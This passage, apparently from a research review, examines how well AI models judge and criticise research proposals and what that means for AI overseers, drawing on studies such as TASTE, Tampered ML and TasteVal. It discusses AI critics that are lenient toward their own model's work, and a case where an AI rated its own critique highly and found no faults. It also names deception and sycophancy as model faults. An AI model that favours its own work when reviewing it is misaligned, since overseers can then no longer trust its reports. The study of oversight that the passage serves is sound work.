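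The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, though the instructions told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. On those 18 pairs, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points.

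Baig and colleagues found that general ability did not guarantee good judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance in the study.

Choosing between proposals is different from criticising them, because a model could find a real flaw in a proposal and still misjudge its overall worth. *Tampered ML* (2026) comes closer to testing criticism. It gives models two designs for a machine-learning experiment, identical except for one planted flaw, and has them pick the sounder one. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and their answers depended on the order of the designs. Real oversight is probably harder, because a proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and there is no flawless copy to compare it with.

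Better criticism could settle only some of the disagreements among the researchers in TASTE. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to classify the reasons for disagreement. In 32% of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found the text confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. A specific criticism that quoted the right sentence or named the missing paper could resolve many of these. Another 44% arose because the researchers had different expectations about what would work, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Pointing to a passage is unlikely to settle a disagreement about whether a technique will work on future AI systems.

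The TASTE labels are also only opinions, since nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out better. Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave each model a fixed research problem, had a separate coding agent run the experiments the model designed, and let the model plan further experiments from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computation and at about a thirtieth of the cost. But the problems were chosen in advance, so the test did not cover the kind of choice TASTE measures.

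### How far peer review is a guide

An overseer reading three AI critiques is in much the same position as an editor reading three reviewers' reports. Both must weigh objections to work they haven't fully checked, and both can waste time on template objections or mistake agreement for proof. Evidence from peer review therefore helps predict what an AI critic will miss and how often a second critic will repeat the first.

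The comparison is weaker when the author is also an AI system, because the author and the critic may share blind spots. Human authors and reviewers who trained in the same field can share them too, but an AI critic may be a copy of the model that did the work. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes in a draft, then notices and corrects six. If the same model acts as the critic, the four remaining mistakes are the ones it is least likely to notice.

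Leniency toward its own model's work can make an otherwise good critic uninformative about that work. Suppose a critic objects to 60% of flawed human work, but only 20% of flawed work by its own model, and to 20% of sound work by either. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a paper by the critic's own model is flawed, an objection should leave that estimate at 50%, as a template objection would, and so should the lack of one.

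Experiments with planted errors don't measure this problem well. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a language model to insert the errors and acknowledges that language models may notice these errors easily, which would make the AI reviewers look better than they are. In the small ICLR study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* also had the AI assess its own critique. The AI gave a rating of 8 and found no faults, while the four people working from the same critique gave ratings of 5 or 6.

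AI critics can still be useful despite shared blind spots. CriticGPT, for example, found errors in ChatGPT's training data that people had missed. Developers could measure the effect of these blind spots by having several models criticise their own and each other's work, then comparing how many confirmed flaws each model finds in its own work and in the others'.

Unlike most editors, overseers of AI systems can have a machine check much of the work. Tests can expose faults in a program, and proof-checking software can verify every step of a formal proof. If an AI critic claims that a program crashes on a certain input, it can supply that input, and the overseer can run the program on it without trusting the critic or understanding the code. These checks make the critic's blind spots matter less, but a test only covers the inputs that someone thought to include, and a verified proof may still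 prove the wrong statement.

Some safety research is easier to delegate to AI because benchmarks can be used to measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, as measured by benchmarks rather than human judges. Chen and colleagues contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where people may judge the work poorly and miss an AI researcher's errors.

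But people still have to choose what to measure. Some questions are hard to quantify, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models (frmsaul, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, 2026). A critic's objection to such a technique may be specific and easy to understand, but no current test could show whether it is right.
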